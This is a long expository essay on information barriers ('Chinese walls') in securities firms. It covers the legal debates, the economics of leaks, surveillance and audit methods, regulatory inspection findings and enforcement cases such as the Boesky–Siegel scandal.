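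In December 1974 the Second Circuit declined to answer the question. Judge Oakes, who wrote the opinion, had earlier voted to hear the appeal, and he admitted in a footnote that he had perhaps failed to appreciate how many issues it involved. The court first wanted to know when Shearson learned the news, whether its wall had really separated the departments, and whether the salesmen had recommended the shares or only solicited orders. No court ever established these facts, because the parties settled, and a judge approved the settlement in 1978. Carter's ruling against Shearson still stood, but the appeals court had neither approved nor rejected it.

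### Should a firm reinforce the wall?

Martin Lipton and Robert Mazur, two of the lawyers on Salomon's brief, developed its position in a 1975 article. They proposed keeping the wall but adding a restricted list and a "no-recommendation" policy, under which brokers stop giving any opinion on a company's shares while the firm has, or is likely to receive, inside information about it. Leonard Chazen argued in the same law review the next year that the wall alone was enough. Lipton and Mazur set out and answered his objections in *The Chinese Wall* (1976).

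Chazen first objected that withholding advice hurts small investors. He argued that nobody in the market knows everything, so advice based on public information is worth having even when a banker at the same firm knows more. A large firm might also have many companies on its list, including some of those that investors care about most. Lipton and Mazur replied that he had no evidence that such advice helps. They pointed to studies of mutual funds, one of which found that buying every share on the New York Stock Exchange in equal amounts would have beaten the funds from 1960 to 1968. They also expected restrictions to be short, because bankers' confidential work for a company usually ends within a limited time and large companies publish important news quickly.

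The second disagreement was about what customers expect. Chazen thought a customer who had bought shares on a broker's advice would want that advice to continue, and would tolerate an occasional recommendation that turned out to conflict with a secret held in another department. Lipton and Mazur thought the customer would much sooner forgive a few weeks of silence than such a recommendation.

Chazen's third objection was that a salesman who does not know the secret has done nothing wrong, so the firm should not be liable for what he says. Lipton and Mazur answered that the salesman speaks for the firm, which has a duty to supervise him. They conceded in a footnote that the Supreme Court had just ruled, in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder*, that customers who sue for damages under the main antifraud rule must allege an intent to deceive, not just negligence. This seems to help Chazen more than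 they allowed, because if the wall worked, it is difficult to say who at the firm intended to deceive the customer.

Chazen also proposed a compromise in which brokers would continue recommending shares unless the firm held a secret so important that no one could reasonably judge the shares without it, such as an imminent takeover bid or the collapse of a company that had seemed sound. This "super-materiality" test fails in practice because, as Lipton and Mazur pointed out, if a firm restricts a share only when it has momentous news, everyone can infer from the restriction that such news is coming.

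Varn would make a wall's legal protection depend on the firm's own interests. He thinks a wall should normally rebut the presumption that the whole firm knows what one department knows, but should give no protection when the firm trades for its own account, because the firm then profits directly at the public's expense. He would also bar a firm from recommending a company's existing shares while it prepares to underwrite new ones, until the formal sales campaign begins. His approach is strictest where the firm is most tempted to misuse information, though a court would still have to decide which kinds of trading count as the firm's own.

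Most of the firms that the SEC staff visited for the 1990 report let their brokers keep taking orders during a secret deal, much as Paine Webber and Chazen had wanted. But they would have held back a research report that their bankers knew to be wrong, which meant using inside information to protect customers. Shearson had told the court that this was illegal.

### Poser and Tuch on walls in law and in practice

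Poser (1988), in *Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes*, questioned the assumption, shared by Lipton, Mazur and Chazen, that a wall could keep a secret. He distinguished between using a wall as a precaution that makes leaks less likely, as the SEC did in the Merrill Lynch settlement, and using it as a legal defence that frees the firm from liability because it has a wall. Poser accepted that walls were sometimes useful as a precaution, but he thought the evidence that they worked was too weak to justify a defence. He suspected that some firms' walls were only "a convenient fiction".

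Much of Poser's evidence consisted of doubts within the industry. In 1986 the New York Stock Exchange proposed letting its specialists, the dealers who see customers' waiting orders in a share, join firms that sold shares to the public if a wall separated the two. Of the 12 industry representatives who commented, six opposed the plan because they expected the wall to fail. The chairman of the London broker James Capel told Poser, "Anyone who believes in Chinese Walls in the secondary markets believes in fairies." His firm had chosen to act only as an agent for customers, so he had a commercial reason to say this. Poser also described a case in which a head trader at First Boston sold a client's shares on inside information without checking the restricted list, though he admitted that the case did not show how often this happened. This evidence gives good reason for suspicion, but Poser had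 no measurements, and he noted that nobody had yet studied how well walls worked in practice.

A firm's size can also make a barrier hard to maintain. In a small firm the same few people run everything, and Poser reports that one practitioner claimed to have a Chinese wall down the middle of his head. In a very large firm a secret can spread by many routes. The *Financial Times*'s legal correspondent suggested that a conglomerate might need as many as 50 walls, and that its partners might have to sit in spacesuits and eat lunch apart.

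Poser's other objection is that even a wall that works can keep managers from seeing what they should supervise, because it withholds information by design. American and British regulation relied on disclosure, on firms policing themselves, and on managers taking responsibility for what their staff do. Firms partly avoid the problem by placing senior managers above the wall, but information can then get around the wall through them.

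Doty and Powers (1988), in *Chinese Walls*, were less pessimistic. They described the procedures as elaborate, effective and good business practice, though they agreed that the courts had never settled the premises behind them. They recommended that firms separate the departments' pay systems, offices and files, and have internal auditors check the wall.

Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, goes further than Poser, arguing that barriers have solved the legal problem of conflicting duties but not the practical problem of leaks. Courts and regulators treat a bank with barriers as several separate firms, although studies of trading suggest that information often passes between its divisions.

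Tuch's main example begins in early 2007, when the telephone company Verizon hired JP Morgan to advise it on buying Rural Cellular. JP Morgan then owned no Rural Cellular shares, but its traders began buying them while its bankers worked on the secret deal. The shares jumped 34 percent when Verizon announced the purchase in July. In 2008 the *Wall Street Journal* asked about this and similar trades, and JP Morgan said that its barriers had kept the news from its traders. That may be true, since the traders could have been skilful or lucky, and regulators had taken no public action when Tuch wrote. Tuch argues that outsiders could not tell whether the barriers had worked, because a conversation between a banker and a trader seldom leaves a trace.

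Tuch gives two reasons why clients do too little to punish a bank that misuses their secrets. The managers who hire the bank are spending their shareholders' money and may not pursue the shareholders' interests. Much of the harm also falls on other people, such as the investors who sold Rural Cellular shares before the announcement. The second reason has limits, because a buyer like Verizon may have to pay more if the bank's purchases push up the target's price before the bid.

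The law has also developed differently in Britain and the United States. When Britain made walls a defence to many of its new conduct rules in 1986, the government said that the older common-law duties still applied. Poser pointed out that a wall might therefore defeat a claim under the rules but not one under the common law. Tuch (2018), in *The Weakening of Fiduciary Law*, finds that British courts have since generally been willing to fit the common-law duties to the regulators' rules. He tentatively concludes that American duties deter firms only weakly, mainly because they are hard to enforce.

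### The incentive to leak

Regulators often depend on private lawsuits, such as those brought by underpaid employees or deceived investors, to help enforce their rules. Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024) point out in *China Walls* that this help is missing inside a bank. The department that leaks information and the department that trades on it have the same owner, so neither has a reason to sue the other. The profit goes to the whole firm, and the people involved can plausibly deny that they spoke. The investors on the other side of the trade lose money, but they traded in an anonymous market and are unlikely to learn why.

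A rough calculation shows how much depends on getting caught. Suppose that after a leak the bank's traders buy 100,000 Birch shares at $40 and sell them at $55, for a profit of $1.5 million. If regulators catch the bank, it must return the profit and pay a penalty of three times as much, the maximum under the 1988 Act for a profit of this size. With a probability *p* of getting caught, the expected gain in millions of dollars is

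1.5 × (1 − *p*) − 4.5 × *p*

which is positive whenever *p* is below 25 percent. Now suppose that clients would also take away $50 million of future fees. The leak then pays only if *p* is below about 2.7 percent. A bank that earns large fees from its reputation for discretion therefore has far more to fear from its clients than from the penalty. But clients can only react to leaks they hear about, so reputation does little to protect secrets that leak without a trace.

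The calculation also treats the bank as one person. A trader may collect a bonus this year and leave before the bank loses any clients, so the calculation understates the temptation to leak. But a merger banker who passes on a secret risks dismissal and prosecution so that another department can make money. If the banker's pay doesn't depend on trading profits, sharing an owner with the trading desk gives the banker little reason to talk, which is why Doty and Powers's advice about separate pay systems matters. The incentive argument is strongest for senior managers whose pay depends on the profits of both sides, and barriers usually let those managers through.

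### Separating the businesses

If common ownership is the source of the problem, the most direct remedy is to forbid it. The United States did this in part with the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which gave commercial banks a year to choose between taking deposits and dealing in securities. Avci, Schipani and Seyhun explain in *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks* that Congress feared a bank could learn that a borrower was in trouble, arrange for the borrower to sell new securities to the public, and use the proceeds to get its own loan repaid. A Senate investigation had heard that National City Bank packaged failed loans as securities and sold them to unsuspecting investors.

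The Glass-Steagall Act did not separate the functions that caused trouble at Merrill Lynch and Shearson. Both were securities firms, and the Douglas and Tidal affairs took place while the Act was in force. To prevent them, Congress would also have had to separate underwriting from brokerage. A 1963 SEC study, which Poser quotes, reasoned that complete separation would require every investor to have a personal broker who served nobody else and never traded for himself.

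London had gone further than New York by requiring members of its stock exchange to act either as brokers for customers or as dealers for themselves, but not both. Britain dropped this rule on October 27, 1986, so that its firms could compete with foreign conglomerates, and adopted walls to deal with the resulting conflicts. Congress removed most of what remained of Glass-Steagall in 1999. After the financial crisis, it partly reversed course with the Volcker Rule, a section of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that banned proprietary trading by banks. Its purposes included reducing risk to the financial system and stopping banks from profiting at their clients' expense. Paul Volcker, the former Federal Reserve chairman for whom the rule is named, said he was not naive enough to think barriers could withstand the pressure for profit and pay.

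European Union law lets firms keep the businesses together and relies on organisational walls between them. The European Commission proposed a similar ban for the largest banks in 2014 but later dropped it. By contrast, an Israeli holding company may not own both a securities dealer and another kind of investment firm, according to Lee and colleagues.

Supporters of separation think keeping the businesses together does too much harm. Avci and colleagues use banks' reported trades in their clients' shares to argue that barriers did not replace the protection Glass-Steagall had given, and they want regulators to enforce the Volcker Rule vigorously. Tuch agrees that the rule removes much of the opportunity to exploit secrets, but considers it inadequate because it covers only certain institutions, has ambiguous definitions, and itself relies on information barriers. For example, a bank may still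 hold shares as a market maker, and to an outsider this can look much like trading for profit.

Poser reports that defenders of combined firms oppose separation because a firm with several businesses can spread its risks, share its administrative and research costs, and compete in more markets. Lipton and Mazur thought that even putting departments in separate buildings or subsidiaries was often "costly and impractical", and that requiring it would come close to forcing firms to sell those departments. The size of the savings from combining businesses is uncertain. Brookings' *Financial conglomerates the future of finance* reports that most studies that found no such savings used data from the 1980s or earlier, and that it was still unclear whether the possible gains justified conglomerates.

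Separation might also fail to stop leaks. Gary Lynch, the SEC's head of enforcement, told the Senate in 1987 that investment bankers have incentives to leak to takeover speculators whether or not their own firm employs any. A banker can call a friend at another firm as easily as a colleague. Separation removes the shared profit, so a banker who leaks to an outsider has to be paid in some other way, as Merrill's clients paid in commissions. But it leaves no single compliance team that can compare what the bankers know with what the traders buy.

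### What data could settle

Some of these disagreements are about what firms owe their customers, such as whether a salesman's ignorance should excuse his employer. These are legal and moral questions that data won't resolve. Other disagreements are over predictions about trading.

Tuch proposes a way to test a single bank for leaks. Over about a year, an analyst would measure the bank's returns on shares about which its bankers held client secrets, and compare them with its returns on other shares, its returns on the same shares when it held no secret, and similar banks' returns. Skilled traders should do well on other shares too, so if the returns are unusually high only when the bank holds a secret, and rivals cannot match them, a leak is the most plausible explanation. Tuch would make banks publish these figures and let regulators fine those that could not rebut the inference.

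Lee and colleagues look at how much firms trade instead of what they earn. When a dealer makes an exceptionally large trade, it probably has valuable information, so a leak to a fund with the same owner would be especially profitable. If the barrier fails, that fund should suddenly trade more than funds with no connection to the dealer. Funds with the same owner and no barrier between them provide a comparison. If they don't react to each other's large trades either, perhaps nobody wanted to share information.

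| Claim | What the data should show if it is true |
|---|---|
| Barriers fail (Tuch) | Unusually high returns on clients' shares, only while the bank holds the secret, which similar banks do not match |
| Barriers work | Ordinary returns on those shares, and no unusual trading by a fund when a dealer with the same owner makes a large trade |
| Barriers are unnecessary | No reaction even between funds with the same owner and no barrier |
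| Common ownership causes the leaks | Fewer leaks between independent firms than between parts of one firm, and lower returns on clients' shares after separation |
| Uninformed advice still helps customers (Chazen) | Customers who follow recommendations made during a secret deal do better than they would have done with no advice |

These tests can miss leaks. Tuch's test covers only deals in which outsiders know the bank held a secret, and it analyzes many trades together, so it could not show whether JP Morgan's traders knew about Verizon's plan. Banks could also try to game the published figures. And if a bank stops its arbitrage desk from trading during every secret deal, as the SEC staff preferred, there are no trades to measure, even if everyone on the desk knows about the deal.

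## How compliance is audited from records, and what inspections have found

Suppose an examiner visits the bank in 2028 and asks whether Project Lantern leaked. The bankers will remember little, and anyone who leaked it has a reason to lie, so the answer has to come mainly from records. Three groups check them. The control room compares trades, messages and access logs with its lists while the deal is still secret. Internal auditors, or a compliance testing team, later check whether the control room did this properly. Regulators examine the firm from time to time and check the work of both.

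Each group depends on what others recorded earlier. If the bankers never told the control room about Birch, the watch list has no entry for it, so the surveillance system produces no alerts about it. An auditor who reviews only the alerts will find nothing wrong. To find missing deals, the auditor has to start from the bankers' own files.

Sacks and Blau (2023) explain in *Investment Banking Compliance* that the 1988 Act lets the SEC seek sanctions against a firm with inadequate procedures even if no improper trade took place.

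### What the control room checks

When the control room adds Birch to the watch list, it first looks back over recent trading to make up for any late reporting by bankers. Proskauer notes that some firms without automatic notification use a look-back for this purpose. A fixed period, such as five business days, is crude, so the control room can instead ask the bankers when they first heard about the deal and search from that date.

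To match each day's trades against the list, the control room must know which accounts belong to staff, their relatives and the firm, including accounts staff hold with other brokers. NASD, the brokers' self-regulator that later became part of FINRA, set out the American standard in a joint memo with the New York Stock Exchange (NASD, 1991). Under that standard, a firm that allows outside accounts must require employees to have copies of their trade confirmations and statements sent to the firm.

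The matching also has to cover everything whose price depends on Birch. A trader who knew about the bid could buy call options, which are rights to buy the shares at a fixed price. A system that checked only share trades would miss the purchase. Some of the 19 brokers covered by an SEC staff report had extended their reviews to warrants, loans, bond options and credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The SEC (2012) listed this as an effective practice when it announced the report.

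Smaller firms in 1990 could review every trade. Larger firms had too many, so they reviewed trades made by staff and trades made for the firm's own account. SEC staff found that two large New York firms also reviewed any security in which trading exceeded a set percentage of total market volume. This test can identify a suspicious security that is not already on a list.

A single purchase of Birch usually means little, so some firms also look for patterns. Proskauer describes systems that flag

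- an account that trades in several listed securities;
- an account that has never traded the security before;
- a newly opened account; and
- a position that makes up a large part of the account.

A customer who bought shares in Birch and in the targets of the bank's two previous takeovers warrants much closer scrutiny than one who bought only Birch, because the information behind all three purchases could have come from the same source.

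Messages are harder to check because there are so many. According to the 2012 report, which Barrack and colleagues quote, most brokers read a random sample of e-mails. If the sample is 1 percent, the control room has a 1 percent chance of reading a single message that gives a secret away. Some brokers therefore also ran targeted checks, for example when someone sent a document marked "internal use only" outside the firm, or a large attachment to an ordinary webmail address. Others read the relevant people's e-mails after a suspicious trade or the announcement of a deal. Examiners found gaps. Some firms checked who had written to whom but not what they wrote, some left out the e-mails of compliance and computer staff, and some did not monitor internal chat rooms.

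The control room can also use access logs and key-card records to compare who *could* reach a secret with who was supposed to. Suppose the deal-team list for Project Lantern has 40 names on October 12, but 46 people can open its folder. The control room has to account for the other six. Perhaps four are computer staff whom somebody forgot to list, one has left the bank, and one moved to the trading floor in September and kept the old permissions. In 2012 examiners were concerned that some firms did not systematically review people who transferred from the private side to the public side. Those firms might well have missed the person who moved to the trading floor.

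When a check produces an alert, a reviewer investigates and records the reason for closing it. NASD's memo suggests asking whether the employee bought an unusually large amount, traded at a suspicious time, or held the shares only briefly. It warns that a job in a "non-sensitive" department may not be a good enough reason to skip the inquiry.

A reviewer could write "Reviewed, no issue" about the clerk who bought 100 Birch shares on October 13. The 2012 examiners considered such a note insufficient because nobody else can judge the decision from it. A useful note would record that the clerk had no access to the Lantern folder, had exchanged no messages with the deal team that month, and had made several other purchases of about $4,000 during the year. An auditor can check each of these facts. The examiners also objected to firms that closed alerts without independent confirmation. Barrack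 and colleagues add that the SEC staff warned against relying heavily on statements from the employees under review.

### Why most alerts are false

Some invented but plausible numbers show what reviewers face. Suppose staff and trading desks make 10,000 trades in listed securities, and one of these is by someone who knows a secret. The surveillance system flags 80 percent of informed trades and only 1 percent of innocent ones. On average it will flag 0.8 informed trades and 1 percent of the other 9,999, which is about 100. The chance that any given alert is real is therefore

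0.8 / (0.8 + 100) ≈ 0.8 percent.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Surveillance system | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of informed trades and 1% of innocent ones | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Flags every informed trade and 1% of innocent ones | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Flags 80% of informed trades and 0.1% of innocent ones | 0.8 | 10 | 7% |
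| First system, plus a second independent test that keeps 80% of real alerts and 5% of false ones | 0.64 | 5 | 11% |

Reducing false alarms makes the alerts much more reliable, while catching every informed trade hardly helps. A second test reduces false alarms the most, but it also discards a fifth of the real alerts. Removing old entries from the watch list reduces false alarms without losing any real alerts. If half of the 10,000 trades are in shares about which the firm no longer has secret information, removing those shares halves the false alerts.

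A reviewer who closed all the alerts in the first row without reading them would be right more than 99 percent of the time. An auditor therefore cannot tell a careful reviewer from a careless one by counting how many alerts turned out to be innocent. The written reasons for closing each alert are much better evidence that the reviewer read it.

A firm can also reduce alerts by ignoring small trades, but anyone who learns the threshold can then stay below it to avoid triggering an alert. Barrack and colleagues describe a surveillance system at Goldman Sachs that ignored suspicious trades with a profit below $650,000. At a gain of $15 a share, someone could buy 43,000 Birch shares and stay under that limit.

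Pattern tests also produce false alarms when a firm has enough customers. Suppose an ordinary customer has a 2 percent chance of buying any given takeover target in the month before the bid. If the purchases are independent, the chance of buying all three of the bank's recent targets is 0.02³, or eight in a million. A broker with 100,000 customers should therefore expect an average of 0.8 customers to do so by luck. The pattern is a good reason to investigate, but investigators still have to find a link to someone who knew about the bids.

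In Britain, firms must report suspicious trades and orders to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Radmore's *FCA updates on STORs and market observations* reports that the FCA received 3,806 of these reports in 2025, or about 15 every working day, mainly about insider dealing in shares. This figure measures how often firms report suspicions, not how many of the trades were illegal or how many illegal trades the firms missed.

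### Testing the control room

An internal auditor can start by sampling deals from the bankers' files and checking that each company was added to the watch list promptly. This finds deals that the control room was never told about. The auditor can also independently match one day's trades against that day's watch list and check that the control room reviewed every match. If it missed one, the system might have had no record of an employee's outside account, or somebody might have entered the wrong code for Birch's options.

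Neither test shows whether reviewers would recognise an informed trade. The calculation above suggests that real cases are too rare to measure this. An auditor could plant a few invented trades among the alerts and count how many the reviewers pass on for investigation. Each invented trade would have a connection to the deal team that a reviewer should discover.

All of this requires the control room to record checks that found nothing, because otherwise an auditor can't tell a clean review from one that nobody did. At Wells Fargo, according to Barrack and colleagues, compliance staff had fallen up to ten months behind with their look-backs and kept no record of those that ended in "no findings". When the SEC investigated an insider trading case there, the firm had no documents to show that those reviews had taken place. NASD's memo had required reviewers since 1991 to initial or sign a record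 when they completed a review.

Keeping compliance independent is also difficult, particularly in small firms where the people who run it work closely with the people they check. The FCA's *Market Watch 83* (2025) describes firms where the board, an internal committee or an outside consultant oversaw compliance, which seemed to help keep its decisions independent.

### What an examiner can expect to find

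Examiners need a standard to compare a firm's records with, and for two and a half years after the 1988 Act they had no clear one. Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), investigated this between February 1990 and July 1991, interviewing regulators and visiting 18 brokers of various sizes in six states and Washington, D.C. GAO's *Clearly Defined "Chinese Wall" Standards Have Been Issued* (1991) criticised the minimum elements in the SEC staff's 1990 report as too vague to test. For example, the SEC staff wanted firms to have "substantial control" of communication between departments but had not said what that involved.

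SEC and industry officials at first told the GAO that brokers were too diverse for specific standards. The GAO kept raising the matter, and in June 1991 the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange issued their joint memo. The GAO found the memo satisfactory but said regulators still had to make sure firms followed it. The GAO's review is good evidence that standards were lacking, but it did not try to measure how well the 18 firms' barriers worked.

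Under the memo, firms must record when they added each security to a list, when they removed it, and who was responsible. For a wall-crossing, they must record the employee's name and department, the date, the company, and who requested it. An investigation record must include the security's name, the starting date, the accounts involved, and a summary of the outcome.

These requirements leave some gaps. A firm need not record why it listed a security if it names a contact person who should know. The reason can be lost if that person forgets it or leaves the firm, and by 2012 examiners were asking for the reasons behind decisions about materiality. Firms also need not record a release date for a wall-crossing. An examiner with only the required facts could see that an analyst learned about Birch on September 21, but not when the analyst was free to publish again.

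### Rebuilding a deal from its dates

FINRA's *Targeted Examination Letter on Information Barriers*, sent in January 2008 as part of a review of firms' barriers, shows what examiners request. Most of the requests are for documents that describe how the barrier is supposed to work, such as organisation charts, training materials, written procedures and an overview of every exception report. A firm that had changed its procedures during the review period also had to send the old version, so that examiners could judge past conduct by the rules in force at the time.

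The most revealing request is for a spreadsheet of every merger or acquisition on which the firm had acted as investment banker. For each deal the firm had to give the client, the security and the firm's role, along with four dates:

- the first contact with the client about the deal;
- the listing of the security on the watch list, restricted list or equivalent;
- the public announcement; and
- the completion of the deal, if it was completed.

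FINRA also asked for information on abandoned deals. These are easy to overlook because no announcement prompts a search for suspicious trades, but a trader could have profited from rumours during the talks.

The letter also asks for all internal investigations of trades by staff or for the firm's own account during 2007, with the same four details that the 1991 memo requires. An examiner can compare these with the spreadsheet and the firm's trading records to see which trades the firm questioned and which it missed.

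Suppose the bank had waited for Alder's engagement letter before it put Birch on the watch list, and that it looked back only five business days. Suppose also that an assistant in the research department bought 2,000 Birch shares on September 22, the day after the analyst who covers Birch crossed the wall. An examiner could assemble this timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Where the examiner finds it |
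|---|---|---|
| September 8 | Alder first calls the bank | Deal spreadsheet, checked against bankers' e-mails and calendars |
| September 21 | Analyst crosses the wall | Wall-crossing log |
| September 22 | Assistant buys 2,000 Birch shares at $40 | Staff trading records |
| October 8 | Bank lists Birch and reviews trades back to October 1 | Watch-list log and trade review |
| November 16 | Alder announces its bid at $55, and the bank reviews trades back to October 5 | Press release and trade review |

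The secret lasted 49 trading days, and for the first 22 the control room was not comparing trades with the list. The bank carried out both reviews as its procedures required, but neither went back as far as September 22, so neither could have found the assistant's purchase. The bank's list of investigations contains nothing about Birch, and the assistant makes $30,000 if the shares rise to the bid price.

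The examiner now has reason to ask whether the assistant worked for the analyst, whether either of them opened a Lantern file, whether they exchanged messages on September 21, and whether the assistant had bought similar amounts of other shares. The answers may show that the purchase had nothing to do with the deal. The timeline shows only that the bank was not watching when it should have been, but that alone may violate the 1988 Act.

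This method relies heavily on the first-contact date, which the firm supplies. A banker who wants to hide a late report can claim that the early calls were general conversation and that the deal began later. Examiners can check the date against e-mails, calendars and the minutes of the commitment committee, but doing this for more than a few deals takes time.

Examiners may not always have that time. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2024), the agency's internal watchdog, surveyed SEC managers and staff who worked on broker examinations. About 45 percent agreed that efforts to meet numerical targets harmed the quality or scope of these examinations. The survey covered all kinds of broker examinations, but if examiners must complete a set number of visits, slow work such as tracing a first-contact date is an obvious thing to cut.

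### What inspectors have found

Most of what outsiders know about barriers in everyday use comes from a few rounds of inspections, some of them in other countries. LeapRate describes a review by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), and the FCA reported in 2025 on several British firms. The table omits the GAO's work because it dealt mainly with standards.

| When | Inspector | Firms | Method |
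|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | SEC staff | Six large New York brokers | Examined procedures and interviewed trading and compliance staff |
| 1989, published in 1990 | SEC staff | 54 asked for written procedures and lists of recent mergers; 23 of them visited | Reviewed surveillance and records, and interviewed compliance, legal and banking staff |
| Published in 2012 | SEC, New York Stock Exchange and FINRA | 19 brokers; the SEC examined six of the largest and the other two examined 13 | Examined compliance with the 1988 Act's requirement |
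| 2014 to 2016 | ASIC | A range of investment banks and brokers in Australia | Reviewed policies and practices, and a sample of transactions |
| About 2020 to 2025 | FCA | Corporate finance firms that advise small and medium-sized companies | Detailed reviews of each firm's controls |

The inspectors did not pick firms at random, so their results can't show how common a given fault was among all firms. The American reviews focused on large firms, and the FCA examined a type of firm it already considered higher-risk. But the same problems appear in reviews decades apart, so they were probably not limited to the firms visited.

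One of them is unrecorded conversation. In 1990 the SEC staff found that most firms failed to keep adequate records of communication between departments. In 2012 examiners still found a significant amount of informal contact between people who had confidential information and people who could profit from it. Proskauer explains that firms considered some of these contacts, such as public-side employees' talks with company insiders, too numerous to document. The firms relied on general prohibitions and expected employees to report themselves. Pinedo quotes the 2012 report's finding that no firm said it had a way to discover confidentiality agreements that employees had made orally or by e-mail without telling the control room.

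Senior managers above the wall were a more serious problem in 2012. At some firms, an executive could learn about a deal from the bankers while also running a sales or trading business. These firms placed few or no restrictions on such executives and kept no record of what they had been told, so the firms had no basis for reviewing trades by the desks that reported to them. This seems easier to fix than informal conversation, because there are few such executives and the control room can log what they receive and review their desks' trades.

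Late listing also persisted from 1990 to 2012. The 2012 examiners found some firms that waited for a formal mandate and others that gave bankers too little guidance on when to report a deal. Others could not detect that a deal they had removed from the database had resumed. If Alder dropped its plan in September and revived it in October, such a bank might leave Birch off the list for the rest of the deal.

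The American inspections all found poor records of trade reviews. The SEC staff called record-keeping "inconsistent at best" in 1987, and in the next inspection they found that firms did not document their daily reviews of trading. By 2012 more firms kept records, but some of those records contained only the word "reviewed".

The 2012 inspections also found whole areas that some firms did not check. Some did not look closely at trading after they had given traders confidential information for business reasons, although they had a record of who knew it and from what date. Others ignored confidential information that came from outside investment banking, for example through an employee who sat on a company's board or a bankruptcy creditors' committee.

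The Australian review found that most firms had suitable policies but applied them inconsistently. iTnews' *Companies are leaking potential insider trading data* quotes ASIC's observations that corporate advisers had bypassed internal controls when they communicated with research analysts, and that firms had added staff to a wall-crossing register without their knowledge. Such a register looks complete to an auditor, but the employees on it do not know that any restrictions apply. The auditor will discover this only by asking them or by requiring a signed acknowledgement for each entry.

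ASIC has since paid more attention to leaks to the press. ION Analytics' *ASIC looks at foreign practices as it enhances scrutiny of deal leaks* reports that ASIC began a targeted review of how firms handle confidential information after details of several deals apparently reached journalists. By May 2024, ASIC was moving from reminders to enforcement, using notices that compel firms to produce records, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ASIC bares its teeth on deal leaks* (2024).

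The most recent findings come from the FCA in September 2025. Some brokers sounded out a large number of investors about a share sale without any process for deciding whom to include. Many investment firms appoint a gatekeeper, who takes the first call and decides which colleagues may receive the confidential information. The FCA saw e-mail chains to which people were added after the gatekeeper had agreed, with no obvious control over who was added or whether the gatekeeper had approved them. Some brokers also asked a second broker to contact more investors, sometimes without telling the company whose shares they were selling. The second broker then has no safe harbour, because it is not acting for the company.

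The FCA also found staff who made personal trades before getting permission or sold before the required holding period ended, and compliance teams that did not follow up. In some cases senior people seemed to have consented to this. Better software would not help much there, since the firm already knew about the breaches.

Inspections appear to improve the records. Two New York firms that the SEC staff criticised for poor documentation in 1987 had some of the best records the staff saw in the next review. By 2012 examiners generally found that the firms had dealt with the concerns raised in 1990 by training staff more formally, documenting wall-crossings better and involving compliance more in the watch list. But the firms knew that examiners would check these things, and better records do not prove that fewer secrets got out.

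None of these inspections measured how often a barrier failed. The 1990 report concluded that firms' systems were generally "well conceived and conscientiously executed", but it also found that most firms lacked the records needed to judge those systems. Its favourable conclusion therefore rested largely on written procedures and interviews with the people responsible for them. That is reasonable evidence of how firms designed their barriers, but weak evidence that the barriers worked.

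### Evidence that never reaches the file

If a banker tells a trader about Birch over dinner and the trader buys the shares the next morning, the control room sees only the purchase, because the conversation left no record. An honest reviewer may well close the alert if the trader has a plausible reason for buying, such as a research report that recommended Birch.

The records contain even less if the trader uses the secret to decide *not* to trade. A trader who was about to sell 20,000 Birch shares at $40 can keep them until the bid and gain $300,000. There is no trade to check against the watch list. American insider trading law covers purchases and sales, so the trader probably hasn't broken it, but the bank has still profited from a client's secret. If the trader had already placed the order and then cancelled it, the cancellation would leave a record, and European law treats a cancellation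 based on inside information as insider dealing.

Interviews can reveal habits that logs don't record. For *The Commercial Bank Trust Department and the "Wall"* (1972), Herman and Safanda interviewed about 300 people from 65 American banks, including former employees, to study the barriers between the departments that lent to companies and the trust departments that invested customers' money. Banks had traditionally encouraged these departments to share what they knew, and in many cases the credit department regularly sent its memos to the trust department. Such habits may continue after a bank forbids them, and an examiner who reads only the current procedures would learn little about them. Former employees have less reason than current ones to protect the firm, though they may remember badly or hold a grudge.

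Some conversations leave a record only outside the firm's systems. When a banker texts a trader from a personal phone, the messages are evidence an examiner would want, but neither the examiner nor the firm's control room can search them. Stephenson Harwood's *Market abuse in focus* calls such "off-channel" communications a growing risk. The law firm also advises firms to control access to inside information carefully when they use outside consultants or contractors, and not to rely on monitoring trades.

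American regulators have fined firms heavily for failing to keep these messages. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay the SEC $125 million and admitted that it had not preserved messages about its business that employees sent by text, WhatsApp and personal e-mail. The employees included managers responsible for making others follow the rules. In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties totaling more than $1.1 billion against 16 more firms for similar failures.

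These penalties were for missing records, and the SEC did not have to show that any message contained a client's secret. Most of the messages were probably about routine business. But a firm that has lost its messages cannot use them to show that its barrier worked. J.P. Morgan Securities received document requests in numerous SEC investigations during those years and often did not search its employees' personal devices. It acknowledged that this had deprived investigators of timely access to evidence.

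## What enforcement cases show

Enforcement cases go deeper into a single firm than inspections do, because investigators can compel testimony and spend years on one trade. In some of the cases below, confidential information got past a barrier. In others, staff could have obtained it but nobody showed that they did, or the firm's written procedures did not cover what its staff were doing.

### Secrets that got out

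The insider trading scandal of 1986 and 1987 came to light through informers rather than trading records. Ivan Boesky, a speculator in takeover shares, named Martin Siegel, formerly the top merger specialist at the brokerage Kidder, Peabody. Boesky had allegedly paid Siegel $700,000 for secrets between 1982 and 1984 (Los Angeles Times, 1987). Siegel pleaded guilty and gave prosecutors information about Robert Freeman, a top trader at Goldman Sachs.

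According to the Los Angeles Times' *Insider Scandals Reveal Cracks in 'Chinese Wall'*, Siegel admitted accepting a tip from Freeman and passing it to Kidder's arbitrage department. The tip was about a takeover bid that David Murdock, a Goldman client, was planning. The government did not say whether Freeman learned of the bid from Goldman's bankers or through his seat on the board of one of Murdock's companies.

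Kidder had little in place to stop the tip. Congressman John Dingell told the securities industry in a speech that Siegel had headed the firm's merger unit and was also the nominal head of its arbitrage department (SEC Historical Society, 1987). Kidder paid about $25 million without admitting guilt. Time reported that Kidder was the first major institution the authorities had penalised in the scandal, and that they alleged it should have known what Siegel was doing. Kidder then hired a consultant to study its controls (Los Angeles Times, 1989).

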